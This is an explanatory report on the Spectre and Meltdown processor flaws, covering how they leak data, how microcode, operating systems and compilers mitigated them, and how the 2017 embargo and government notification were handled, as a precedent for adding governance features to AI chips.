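# Spectre and Meltdown as a precedent for emergency hardware-security changes

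## The flaws and the ways a sold chip can be changed

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in the design of computer processors. Both let a program work out data it has no permission to read, such as another program's passwords, from traces the processor leaves when it works ahead and then discards the result. Several groups of researchers found the flaws in 2017. The affected chips, from Intel, AMD and makers that use designs by the British company Arm, were in billions of devices, and their circuits could not be changed. Chipmakers and software companies updated software and the processors' internal code within months, but protection in the circuits had to wait for new products. These two timescales are useful to anyone planning an urgent hardware change, including the proposed features that would let a government verify or limit the use of AI chips.

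### How the three variants leak data

A processor is much faster than main memory. Fetching one value from memory takes several hundred clock cycles, so designers put a cache on the processor, which is a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, told a workshop in October 2018 that caching makes computers at least 100 times faster, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. As a side effect, anyone who can time a read can tell whether the value was already in the cache.

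Speculative execution is another way to avoid waiting. Programs are full of branches, points at which the next instruction depends on a condition. If the condition depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome, saves a checkpoint and continues along the predicted path. When the value arrives, the processor either keeps the results or discards them and returns to the checkpoint. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers had assumed wrong predictions were harmless to security because the processor discards their results.

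Memory isolation is the rule that a program may read only its own memory. The operating system assigns each program a range of memory and reserves another for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor enforces the boundary. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) explains that operating systems typically map most or all of the machine's physical memory into the kernel's range. A program that can read the kernel's memory can therefore read nearly everything in memory, including other customers' data on some shared cloud servers.

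The leak works roughly like a trick played on an archive clerk. A visitor may order any of ten numbered volumes but may not see a sealed personnel file. He requests the volume whose number matches the last digit of the salary in that file. While a supervisor checks the visitor's card, the clerk saves time by opening the file, seeing that the digit is 7, and bringing volume 7 to the desk. The supervisor refuses the request, but the volume stays on the desk. The visitor then orders all ten volumes openly. Volume 7 arrives at once while the others take ten minutes, so he learns the digit. The clerk's head start corresponds to speculative execution, and the desk corresponds to the cache.

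All three variants end with a secret value determining which piece of memory enters the cache. They differ in how the attacker gets the processor to read the secret.

Variant 1, bounds check bypass, exploits a safety check inside trusted code. A careful program that receives a position in a list first checks that the position lies within the list. An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one far outside the list. The processor reads the forbidden location and uses what it finds there before the check has finished. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, used this to read the Linux kernel's memory from an ordinary user's program at about 2,000 bytes per second on one Intel server chip. He had not found an exploitable instance of the pattern in existing code, and his demonstration relied on a part of the kernel that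 runs small programs supplied by users.

Variant 2, branch target injection, exploits jumps whose destination the program has to look up in memory. The processor predicts the destination from a record of recent jumps, and code in one program can influence the predictions made for another. An attacker can therefore make the processor speculatively execute a different part of the victim's code from the one intended, chosen because it happens to leak data. Horn did this from inside a virtual machine, the slice of a server that a cloud customer rents, and read the host kernel's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second. The attack needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and he wrote it for one Linux build that was already outdated.

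Variant 3, rogue data cache load, is Meltdown, and it does not rely on the victim's code. The attacker's own program reads a kernel address. The processor rejects the read, but on affected chips it does so only after the next instructions have used the value. Horn inferred from the chips' behavior that they do not wait for the permission check because waiting would slow down reads. Lipp and colleagues extracted up to 503 kilobytes per second, about 250 times Horn's rate for variant 1, and found that the attack works on Intel designs going back to at least 2010.

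Meltdown was the worse leak but the easier one to stop. KAISER, a change in how operating systems map the kernel's memory, blocks most of it but does nothing against Spectre, which Kocher and colleagues demonstrated on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors. Spectre exploits behavior the processor's designers intended, rather than a single permission check that comes too late. Intel told Horn that the affected chips were working within their specification.

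### Who can change what after sale

Once a chip is in a customer's machine, its maker can change its behaviour only through code. Different companies control different layers of that code. Most of it carries a cryptographic signature, which lets the machine verify who issued the code and that nobody has altered it since.

| Layer | Who writes the change | Who signs it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
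| Applications and compilers | Software developers; compiler makers supply new tools, and developers rebuild their programs with them | The developer or distributor | The user or administrator, often through automatic updates |
| Operating system | The operating-system vendor | The same vendor | The administrator, often through automatic updates |
| Firmware (BIOS) | The chipmaker supplies base code; the computer or motherboard maker adapts it | Usually the computer or motherboard maker | The machine's owner |
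| Microcode | The chipmaker alone | The chipmaker | The BIOS or operating system loads it at every start, once the owner has installed the package |
| Circuit | The chipmaker, in a new design | Nobody | Nobody; the owner has to buy a new chip |

A compiler translates a developer's source code into a processor's instructions. A better compiler protects only programs rebuilt with it, so the top layer takes the longest to cover completely, even though each change there is easy. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages a device. It includes the BIOS, which runs before the operating system, and the code that manages an AI accelerator.

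Microcode, the layer closest to the circuit, is vendor-signed code inside the processor that governs how some instructions behave. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) worked out how updates operate on AMD chips released between 2003 and 2013. The permanent microcode is stored in read-only memory. An update goes into a small separate memory, with a list of up to eight places where the processor should switch from the permanent code to the replacement. On those chips, hard-wired logic decoded the common, fast instructions and microcode handled the complicated ones, so an update could change only part of what the processor did. Koppe and colleagues judged that changing hard-wired logic in chips already deployed is not economically viable. They could not inspect Intel's updates, which Intel has signed since 1995, or AMD's later ones, and assumed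 that the mechanism is similar.

An update can add new controls to a chip as well as patch errors. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* gives the example of IA32_SPEC_CTRL, a register that Intel added to existing processors and that software can use to restrict speculation. Existing software ignores such a control until its developers change it, so this kind of repair is complete only when the chip company and the software company have both shipped updates and the owner has installed them.

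Microcode updates are also lost when the machine restarts, so the BIOS or operating system has to load them again each time. Intel prefers the BIOS, because the update is then active before almost any other code runs. The operating system can load a newer version shortly afterwards or while the machine is in use, but some parts of an update take effect only if they load early. Operating-system vendors package and sign the files for their users, as Intel's *Loading Microcode from the OS* describes. On some systems, a BIOS update may be the only option, and the owner then depends on the computer maker to supply it.

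Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) describes a case in which this middle step was unavoidable. EntrySign is a flaw in how AMD's Zen processors check the signature on microcode, and a complete repair requires a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer. The signature is meant to prevent unauthorized changes to a processor's behaviour, and AMD rated the flaw as high severity because an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* reported that AMD had sent new firmware for its latest chips to motherboard makers late the previous month. Each maker then had to integrate and validate it for every board model, and only MSI had released an update by the time the article appeared, for some of its boards.

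AMD's remedy included a way for a customer running a protected virtual machine on someone else's server to check whether the host has enabled the mitigation. The customer does this by requesting an attestation, which is a signed report from the chip about its identity and the code it is running.

### Mitigations, silicon fixes and the timetable

A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit but leaves the flawed circuit in place. A silicon fix changes the circuit, so only chips made after the change have it. Code in the upper four layers can therefore only mitigate Spectre and Meltdown. At the 2018 workshop, Kocher said the microcode mitigations slowed processors significantly, addressed only part of the problem, and made machines unstable in their hurried first versions. He and his co-authors had already called for new processor designs and clearer published rules on what a processor may leak.

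New designs don't fix chips that have already been sold. The installed base, meaning all the chips of a kind in use at a given time, changes only as manufacturers redesign a processor, test it, build it into machines and sell them, and as owners retire their old ones. Kocher estimated in a talk that it could take up to 30 years for factories to stop making vulnerable designs altogether. That figure is an upper limit, based on old processor models that are still used in industrial and household equipment. Computers that owners replace every few years would be replaced with new designs much sooner.

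A stepping is a numbered revision of one chip design. Intel assigns a new one when it improves the manufacturing process or when it fixes or removes a feature. A product generation is a family of chips sold under a new name, and it may or may not contain a new core design. For instance, Intel's microcode guidance lists the later server families Cascade Lake and Cooper Lake under the older Skylake design. A promise to fix a flaw "in the next generation" can therefore mean a modest revision of an existing core or a wholly new one, and these take very different amounts of time. Intel also files its microcode updates by family, model and stepping, so it has to build and test many files for one repair.

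On 1 June 2017 Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. An embargo followed, which is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date so that vendors can prepare repairs. The flaws became public on 3 January 2018, and operating-system mitigations and the first microcode came out around that date. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its microcode because it caused unexpected restarts. By early April, ten months after the report, Intel had released replacement microcode for most of the chips it intended to repair. It launched its first laptop processors with a silicon fix for variant 3 at the end of August 2018 and a server family with built-in fixes in April 2019. AMD's Zen 2 processors, with hardware changes against Spectre, went on sale in July 2019, twenty-five months after the report.

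### Governance features

A governance feature is a function in or attached to an AI chip that lets an outside party verify or limit how the chip's owner uses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several that exist mostly as proposals. One reports a chip's location. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a key that the owner cannot extract, and the delay gives an estimate of how far away the chip is. Another is a renewable licence to run. The chip meters its own work, for example in clock cycles, and slows down or stops when it has used up the amount that a signed licence permits, until the owner obtains a new one. Interest in such tools has become more urgent in 2026, and in July employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for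 tools to pace AI development. The letter does not bind governments or chipmakers, but it makes a sudden request for these features easier to imagine, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the lead times are too long for research to begin only when the need arises. A feature could be added to chips already running in data centres if firmware can deliver it, but not if it needs a new circuit.

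## Sorting what could be repaired without new silicon

After Horn's report, the chipmakers first had to decide whether each flaw could be repaired in microcode or software, without changing the circuit. Horn sent them some ideas for mitigations but left the design and testing to them because they knew how their circuits worked. When the flaws became public seven months later, the researchers who had found Meltdown still could not tell whether a full fix needed new hardware or only new microcode, because no public document covered the question.

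In January 2018, Microsoft published a table of its Windows repairs, reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft details the performance impact of its Spectre Meltdown patches*. Variants 1 and 3 needed only changes to Windows and its browsers, while Variant 2 also needed new microcode.

### Variant 3: taking the kernel out of the program's memory map

The processor translates every address a program uses into a physical memory address by looking it up in page tables, which the operating system writes. Each entry records whether an ordinary program may use that address. Before 2018, operating systems put the kernel in every program's page tables and relied on these permission marks to keep the program out. This was fast because the processor could enter the kernel without changing tables. Variant 3 defeated the permission marks because affected chips used the forbidden value before acting on the marks.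 However, the attack still needed an address that the page tables could translate.

Meltdown's discoverers considered several changes to the processor. Turning off out-of-order execution, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, would have stopped the attack but slowed the processor drastically. Making every read wait for its permission check would have slowed all memory access. They preferred adding a control bit that would reserve half of the address range for the kernel, so that the processor could reject a forbidden read by checking only its address. That would have required new logic in the chip.

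An operating system can produce a similar separation with the page tables it already controls. The technique is now called kernel page-table isolation, and it works as follows:

1. The kernel keeps two sets of page tables for each program. One covers everything. The other covers the program's own memory and the few pieces of kernel code and data that the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel.
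2. While the program runs, the processor uses the reduced set. An attempt to read most kernel addresses finds no translation, so there is no value to leak.
3. When the program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, the entry code switches the processor to the full set. It does this by writing to CR3, the register that holds the location of the current page tables.
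4. The kernel does the work and switches back to the reduced set before the program resumes.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* reports that writing to CR3 takes about a hundred clock cycles. The kernel does this on entry and again on exit, so each system call takes roughly two hundred cycles longer. This slows programs that constantly read files or network traffic more than programs that mostly calculate. Older chips without a feature called PCID slow down further, because every write to CR3 empties the processor's cache of recent address translations. PCID labels the translations so that they can stay in the cache after the switch.

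Much of this work predated the report to the chipmakers. In *KASLR is Dead* (2017), Gruss, Lipp and colleagues described a version called KAISER, which they had built to solve a different problem. Operating systems load the kernel at a random address so that an attacker who finds a bug in it does not know which addresses to target. Several groups had shown that a program could discover the kernel's address by timing how the processor handled attempts to access kernel memory. KAISER prevented this by removing almost all of the kernel from the program's page tables. Four of the paper's six authors later helped discover Meltdown.

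Earlier researchers had proposed the same separation, but one group suspected that it would be too slow to use. The kernel also cannot simply delete entries from the tables that a program's threads share, because some threads may be running inside the kernel while others run outside it. KAISER therefore gives each program a second set of tables. Building it also required identifying every location that an Intel-type processor needs during the switch between sets. The working version on Ubuntu Linux slowed the machine by 0.28%.

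Gruss offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017, four weeks before Horn's report, in the message *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*. Within days a developer found that one build task ran about 10% slower on an older Intel server chip, and Gruss replied that the overhead was below 1% only on very recent processors. The prototype was also not ready for the main version of Linux. According to the article *KAISER*, Dave Hansen, a developer at Intel, modified it heavily over several revisions. By 18 December developers were writing its documentation under the new name.

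A planner who assumes a deep operating-system change takes seven months should allow for this head start. The Linux repair took eight months from the first public patch to the end of the embargo, and the research behind that patch had taken longer still. Microsoft and Apple also adopted KAISER's principle, so they did not have to invent their own defence.

The change was risky because it altered the code that runs every time the processor enters the kernel. Mistakes there can crash a machine during start-up or at its first interrupt. The Linux developers added a safeguard that makes a program crash immediately if the kernel fails to switch back to the reduced tables, so that testers notice the error. They also gave administrators a start-up option to turn isolation off. The small part of the kernel that both sets of tables must contain remains exposed. It should hold no secrets, but Meltdown's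 discoverers warned that it could contain addresses that help an attacker locate the rest of the kernel.

### Variant 1: barriers and masks in each program

Page-table isolation does not protect against variant 1, because the victim's own code reads the secret and is allowed to. Developers have to change the code itself wherever a safety check comes before a sensitive read, and they have two main ways to do so.

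One repair for variant 1 is to insert a barrier between the check and the read. Intel (2018) recommends an instruction called LFENCE, which prevents later instructions from running, even speculatively, until the earlier ones have finished. The processor then has to know the result of the check before it performs the read. LFENCE was already present in the chips Intel had sold. Spectre's discoverers found that it appeared to block the attack but that Intel did not guarantee this in its manuals. After reading a draft of their paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the instruction's documentation to include the guarantee.

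The other way is masking. An ordinary safety check is a branch, and the processor may guess its outcome. Masking adds a calculation that doesn't depend on the guess and turns an out-of-range value into a harmless one. Intel's example loads an item from a list and replaces it with zero if the requested position was too high. Even if the processor has guessed wrongly, the code that follows receives a zero instead of a secret it could leak. The Linux kernel documentation describes a ready-made function for this, array_index_nospec().

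Masking comes with a weaker guarantee. Intel said the instructions masking relies on restrain speculation on its current processors but might not on future ones. Intel also described a theoretical gap in which the processor may briefly compare the position with the list's old length if the program has just changed that length.

Finding every place that needs protection is harder. A compiler could insert a barrier after every branch, but Spectre's discoverers expected this to slow programs severely. Protecting only the routines that handle passwords or keys isn't enough, because an attacker can exploit any suitable code in the same program. Searching for code that reads from lists isn't enough either. According to another page of the Linux kernel documentation, variant 1 can affect any conditional check, including some in the code that handles entry to the kernel.

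Microsoft started with the most exposed software, rebuilding parts of Windows with protection and changing its two browsers so that code on a web page could not carry out the attack. Other developers had to protect their own programs. The release of the first variant 1 fixes can therefore be dated, but the completion of the repair cannot. Old programs whose developers have disappeared may never be repaired.

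### Variant 2: new controls, and a way to avoid the prediction

Variant 2 was harder to repair because software had no documented way to control the part of the processor at fault. Spectre's discoverers suggested clearing the stored jump predictions whenever the processor switched between programs, but they knew of no defined way to do it. In *Retpoline*, the Google engineer Paul Turner's account of his own defence, he explains that a program can tell the processor where to jump but cannot instruct it not to guess while it waits for the destination.

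Intel's answer was to add three controls through microcode. Each closes a different route by which one program can influence another's predictions.

**Indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS)** protects privileged software from less privileged software. When a program calls the kernel, the kernel sets a bit in a control register, and the program's earlier jumps can no longer affect how the processor predicts the kernel's indirect jumps. On some processors, the kernel has to write the bit again at every entry, even if it is already set. IBRS does not protect programs at the same privilege level from each other.

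The **indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB)** is a single command that the operating system issues when it switches from one program or virtual machine to another. It prevents whatever ran before the command from controlling predictions made after it.

**Single thread indirect branch predictors (STIBP)** stops one thread on a core from controlling the other's indirect branch predictions. Many Intel cores run two threads at once, and the threads may share predictors. Intel suggested STIBP for programs with especially sensitive data but advised against leaving it on for all programs, because it slowed both threads significantly on existing chips.

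AMD (2018) defined controls with the same three names. Its chips report them to software differently from Intel's, so operating-system developers had to write separate code to detect them.

Google first tried to protect its servers by disabling the processor features involved. The company said in ITPro Today's *Google technique offers Spectre vulnerability fix no performance loss* that this slowed many applications considerably, and that one application's speed could depend on what else was running on the same core. Turner then developed a technique he called retpoline, which avoids the vulnerable prediction entirely.

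Retpoline makes use of a separate predictor for function returns. When a program calls a function, the processor records the place to return to in two locations. One copy goes on the stack, an area of ordinary memory that the program can change. The other goes into a short internal list, which the processor uses to predict where the return will go. Retpoline deliberately makes the two copies disagree:

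1. It replaces the risky jump with a call to a fixed location. The call records a return address in both places, and this address leads to an endless loop.
2. It overwrites the copy on the stack with the destination that the program really wants.
3. It executes a return. The processor predicts the destination from its internal list and speculatively runs the loop, which does nothing. When it has read the real destination from the stack, it discards the loop and jumps there.

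An attacker cannot redirect the processor's guess, because the program has already set where that guess will go. Speculating at that point also saves no time, so the jump takes about as long as it would with prediction switched off.

Turner proposed the technique to Linux developers on 4 January 2018, the day after the disclosure. Google licensed it free of charge. Of the two main open-source compilers, GCC had a version available and LLVM had one under review. Developers still had to rebuild their software with the updated compilers. Turner thought most programs could wait, because an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the victim's code and its position in memory. He gave priority to operating systems and to hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, because many computers run nearly identical copies of them.

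Even this software repair depended partly on the chipmaker. The internal list holds a limited number of return addresses. If it runs out, a processor may use another predictor, possibly the vulnerable one, so the operating system sometimes has to refill the list. Intel's *Retpoline* adds that some processor models need updated microcode to make their behaviour predictable enough for the technique to work.

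Neither approach ended the problem. Later guidance from Intel describes attacks within a single privilege level, such as in a browser that runs code from web pages. Several years after the disclosure, Oracle noted that researchers had found several new forms of variant 2 and that the mitigations were still changing. Linux developers added documentation for another related flaw, Indirect Target Selection, in May 2025.

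### What a microcode update can change

Microcode updates added the three controls to chips that customers already owned, but the way these updates work limits what a chipmaker can add.

The chipmaker encrypts and signs each update, and the processor has to verify and load it again at every startup. Microsoft (2018) noted that the computer maker decides when to release the update to customers.

At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019), Ernie Brickell, who had led a security architecture review team at Intel, explained why updates are encrypted. Encryption protects Intel's designs and helps to protect the update against tampering. It also makes it harder for an attacker to work out the flaw from its repair and attack machines that have not yet been updated. However, many processors contain the same key. Brickell thought that a sophisticated attacker might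 be able to extract it, probably without leaving any sign.

Microcode is a sequence of small operations for circuits that already exist. An update can reorder those operations, use a function that software could not reach before, or make an existing command do more, but it cannot add a circuit that compares two values or a place to store a new kind of label. It also cannot change the common instructions that the processor handles without microcode, as Koppe and colleagues found on older AMD chips. An ordinary memory read is probably one of these instructions on Intel's chips too, which would help explain why microcode was not part of the fix for variant 3.

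AMD's *Technical Update Regarding Speculative Return Stack Overflow* (2024) describes new microcode that makes the existing IBPB command clear an additional kind of prediction on Zen 3 and Zen 4 cores. The command already cleared it on the older Zen and Zen 2 cores. The three original controls probably worked in a similar way. Intel specifies their effects without describing the circuits behind them, but it says that STIBP slows existing chips because it disables some of their predictors. This implies that the chips already had a way to disable them.

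Microcode can also contain the same type of flaw as other software. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) reports that some instructions run as small programs with their own branches, which the processor can mispredict. The researchers found two new vulnerabilities of this kind in Intel's Goldmont design. Their proposed defence uses operations that select between two values, much as masking does in ordinary programs.

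Brickell said that designers make as much of a system patchable as they can, but that some hardware always remains fixed, such as the hardware that validates a patch. If an update could replace the component that checks updates, an attacker who got one malicious update accepted could install a checker that accepts everything. AMD mitigated EntrySign, the flaw in its signature checking, with new firmware, so some of the checking process can be repaired. But the chain of checks has to begin with something that no update can alter, and a mistake in that part can't be repaired without replacing the chip.

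### Where each repair ended up

| Variant | Layer that carried the repair | Existing feature it used | Who had to act | What stayed unrepaired on sold chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Meltdown) | Operating system | Page tables | Operating-system vendors, then owners | The late permission check; a small part of the kernel that programs can still reach |
| 1 (Spectre) | Applications, compilers and operating system | LFENCE and ordinary arithmetic instructions | Compiler makers and the developers of each exposed program, then users | Checks that nobody has found; programs that nobody has rebuilt |
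| 2 (Spectre), with new controls | Microcode and operating system | Predictor functions that microcode could reach | Chipmakers, computer makers and operating-system vendors, then owners | Attacks within one level of privilege; forms discovered later |
| 2 (Spectre), with retpoline | Compilers and operating system | The separate predictor for returns | Compiler makers and software developers, then owners | Programs that nobody has rebuilt; returns that fall back on another predictor |

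Operating-system vendors mitigated Meltdown (variant 3), the most serious flaw on Intel's chips, in their own software. The change needed no microcode, so they could finish it without waiting for Intel. A flaw's severity and its depth in the circuit do not determine which layer can be changed to repair it or whose schedule matters most. When Intel's January microcode proved faulty, Microsoft released an update that disabled only the mitigation for variant 2 and left the protection against Meltdown in place.

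An update cannot add circuits, so a quick repair was possible only where the chip already had a feature that could be used for it. It was not obvious which existing features would help. Engineers had built page tables to manage memory and the return predictor to save time, not to defend against speculative leaks. Outsiders could not see some of the useful features until the chipmaker exposed or documented them. Anyone planning an urgent change to chips already in use should therefore start by asking the chipmaker for a list of what the chip can already do, including functions never offered to customers. If nothing on the list will work, the change has to wait for new silicon.

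## Coordinating the repair in secret

No chipmaker could deliver these repairs alone, so each had to share the secret with other companies. Bringing in another company could speed up the work but also made a leak more likely. Those running the embargo had to decide whom to tell and when, which determined how much time each company had to prepare.

### June to August 2017: the chipmakers and a missed sentence

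Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Under that rule, the report Horn sent to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 would have become public on 30 August.

The first report covered only variants 1 and 2. Horn (2018) explains that his team had discussed the Meltdown attack but thought it was unlikely to work. They later tested it and reported it before 28 July, when the researcher Anders Fogh published his own unsuccessful attempt. The chipmakers therefore had less time to deal with Meltdown, the most serious flaw, than with the other two, but they still had at least 159 days before the disclosure.

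Google's own incident response team learned of the flaws in mid-July, 45 days after Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers, according to SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). Project Zero tells only the owner of a flawed product, so that nobody can accuse it of giving Google an early warning. It said in its email to the chipmakers that it had not told Google and that they were now responsible for informing anyone else who needed to know. Matt Linton, a member of the incident response team, said the chipmakers missed this passage, which came about a third of the way through the message. They began contacting companies such as Microsoft but assumed Google already knew. Google's engineers went on to make a very useful contribution, retpoline, but this mistake left them with a fifth less time to work.

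Project Zero granted an extension on 7 August. Intel (2018) wrote in its reply to a House committee that Project Zero moved the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies. According to AppleInsider, AMD said the deadline moved in two steps, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. The final date made the planned embargo 222 days long, about two and a half times the usual period. Project Zero controlled the date, while the chipmakers decided whom to tell before then.

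### October to December: a slowly widening circle

For the first five months, information mostly passed between each chipmaker and its own partners. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) describes a panel where Christopher Robinson, who led product security at the Linux company Red Hat, said chipmakers rarely talk to one another and don't like sharing information. The joint effort did not cover web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies it had built a working attack on browsers.

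In early November, representatives of the chipmakers, the researchers and a few affected companies met in person. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, called the meeting the turning point. He gave Turner particular credit for explaining retpoline to Microsoft and other companies, even though Google and Microsoft compete. Linton said that until then everyone had been afraid to talk to one another.

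Computer makers joined later still. SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* (2018) describes a confidential Intel memo showing that Intel first told them about variant 2 on 29 November. Intel supplied the first microcode for that variant on 24 December. Computer makers therefore had 35 days' notice before the public disclosure, but only 10 days with the microcode, over Christmas and New Year. Intel later had to recall some of that microcode.

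Red Hat also learned of the flaws at the end of November. It is one of several companies and volunteer groups that make Linux distributions, which package the Linux kernel with other software. These groups normally work together on security repairs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said Intel kept Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical apart, so each built a different repair, and never told Oracle. After several kernel developers protested, Intel let the three companies talk to one another in the last week of December, leaving them at most nine days before the disclosure to compare their work. Debian, a widely used distribution, received no warning. Kroah-Hartman's remarks come from an eWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*, and they are one side's account. However, Robinson separately said he had to be "very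 vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included. Kroah-Hartman also credited Intel with handling later flaws better.

### How the secret came out

By December several groups had found the flaws independently. Researchers at Graz University of Technology, where KAISER originated, rediscovered Meltdown that month. Horn lists ten outside researchers, including the Graz group, who reported some of the flaws before the disclosure.

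The Linux repair also provided clues. Linux developers review code on public mailing lists, so they could hide the reason for the page-table change but not the change itself. KAISER's original purpose gave them an innocent explanation, but some experts still worked out that operating-system developers were preparing for what looked like a critical processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018). In late December an AMD engineer commented in a public discussion group on how the company's processors handle "speculative references", according to Microsoft's reply to the House committee, quoted in SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal* (2018).

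The Register published the story on 2 January 2018, as Digital Trends reported. Intel confirmed the flaws and Google published its own account the next day, six days before the planned date.

Losing those six days cut the chipmakers' expected preparation time by 3% and the computer makers' by 15%. Companies that had not been told in advance had no time to prepare. A House committee letter cited a complaint by the security chief of the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to GeekWire.

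*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) lists some of the faults that followed. A Windows update left some AMD computers unable to start. The first Meltdown repair for Windows 7 accidentally let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the machine. Manion attributes the faults to the complexity of processors and operating systems and, in some cases, to a lack of lead time. His list does not separate the two causes, so it can't show how many faults a longer warning would have prevented. Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers in advance, as Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reported, but its changes still stopped some antivirus software from working.

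### How the 216 days were divided

The disclosure came 216 days after the first report. The table shows how much of that time each group had.

| Group | Learned of the flaws or joined the work | Days before 3 January | Share of the 216 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June (variant 3 by 28 July) | 216 | 100% |
| Google's incident responders | Mid-July | 171 | 79% |
| Developers working on browser repairs | Late October | About 70 | About a third |
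| Computer makers | 29 November | 35 | 16% |
| Red Hat | End of November | About 35 | About 16% |
| Linux distributors, working together | Last week of December | 3 to 9 | 1% to 4% |
| Debian, US-CERT, CERT/CC and the public | 3 January | 0 | 0% |

Cloud operators fell at both ends of this range. Google had 171 days' notice, and Microsoft probably had more, because the chipmakers contacted it but assumed Google already knew. Cloud companies left out of the secret coordination had none.

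An estimate of seven months for an emergency repair is based on the time the chipmakers had. The companies that had to deliver the microcode to customers had five weeks. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because computer makers could not test the microcode before it existed. But Google lost 45 days because of a misread email, and the Linux distributors were kept separate by choice. A better-run embargo could have given both more time without moving the disclosure date.

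### The dispute over telling governments

On 24 January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to explain the embargo. None of the companies had given advance warning to US-CERT, then the federal government's computer emergency team, or to CERT/CC, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate repairs. Both organisations learned of the flaws on 3 January.

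Intel said in its defence that it had followed standard practice and told only companies that could help protect users. It sells components, so it needed computer makers and cloud companies to deliver its repairs. It argued that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without producing repairs sooner. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but news of the flaws leaked first. Intel also judged that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they do not run untrusted programs. It had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

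The last point is weak evidence of safety. Sri Sridharan, who directed the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, told senators there was no way to track whether anyone had used the attacks, according to MeriTalk (2018).

The other replies show that nobody in the chain had a duty to tell the government. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that Google left the chipmakers to decide whether to do so. AMD pointed out that federal guidance made reporting voluntary and directed vulnerability reports to CERT/CC rather than US-CERT.

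The Senate Commerce Committee wrote to 12 organisations in February and held a hearing on 11 July, at which Intel declined to testify. Senators were especially angry that Chinese companies had learned of the flaws before the US government. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Intel's early notices went to a small group of customers, including Alibaba and Lenovo. John Thune, the committee's chairman, said the committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew before the disclosure. He conceded that involving Huawei was "perhaps necessary" but said its ties to the Chinese government raised further questions about supply-chain security.

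Intel's rule explains why Chinese firms could be on the list, since Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a cloud service. But the rule is limited, because a company's ability to help with a repair has no bearing on whether its government might learn of the flaw and use it. In its letters, the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws, but neither the letters nor press accounts of the hearing offer evidence that one did.

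Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, said Intel had been notifying customers, including Chinese ones, "for seven months" before it told the government (Bay News 9, 2018). That figure probably overstates the notice given to computer makers such as Lenovo, which had about five weeks if Intel followed the schedule in its memo. Alibaba may have known for longer, because cloud companies joined at different times.

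Thune said IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before 3 January. Despite an apparent conflict, this is compatible with the House replies, because IBM was not one of the seven companies the House asked. The House also asked specifically about US-CERT and CERT/CC, while the Senate asked about any government agency.

Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, testified that Arm had notified the federal government before the disclosure, after notifying the manufacturers that use its designs. That contradicts Thune's statement that only IBM had reported doing so. Her testimony could still be consistent with Arm's reply to the House if Arm contacted an agency other than US-CERT. MeriTalk's account of the hearing doesn't name the agency or give the date, so the conflict remains unresolved.

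CERT/CC took a position between the companies and the senators. Manion, who managed its vulnerability analysis, called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. Intel had cited CERT/CC's guide to coordinating repairs as one of the standards it followed. Manion, whose team wrote the guide, replied that existing guidance already allowed companies to tell governments sooner.

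Intel and Manion disagreed about the purpose of advance notice. Intel considered whether a recipient could help write or deliver a repair. Manion also wanted to reach people who would have to advise others or decide whether to install it. He warned that operators of industrial systems should test these updates thoroughly first, and that the surprise had drawn attention away from possibly more urgent security problems. An early warning would have helped these advisers and operators even if it did not speed up the engineering.

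Manion accepted that every additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, but he thought the risk from the government's emergency teams was small. He knew of no leaks by US-CERT or its counterpart for industrial systems. In tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, he knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. Manion was relying on his memory, and CERT/CC has an interest in being included, but the companies offered no comparable record showing that telling the government would have been dangerous.

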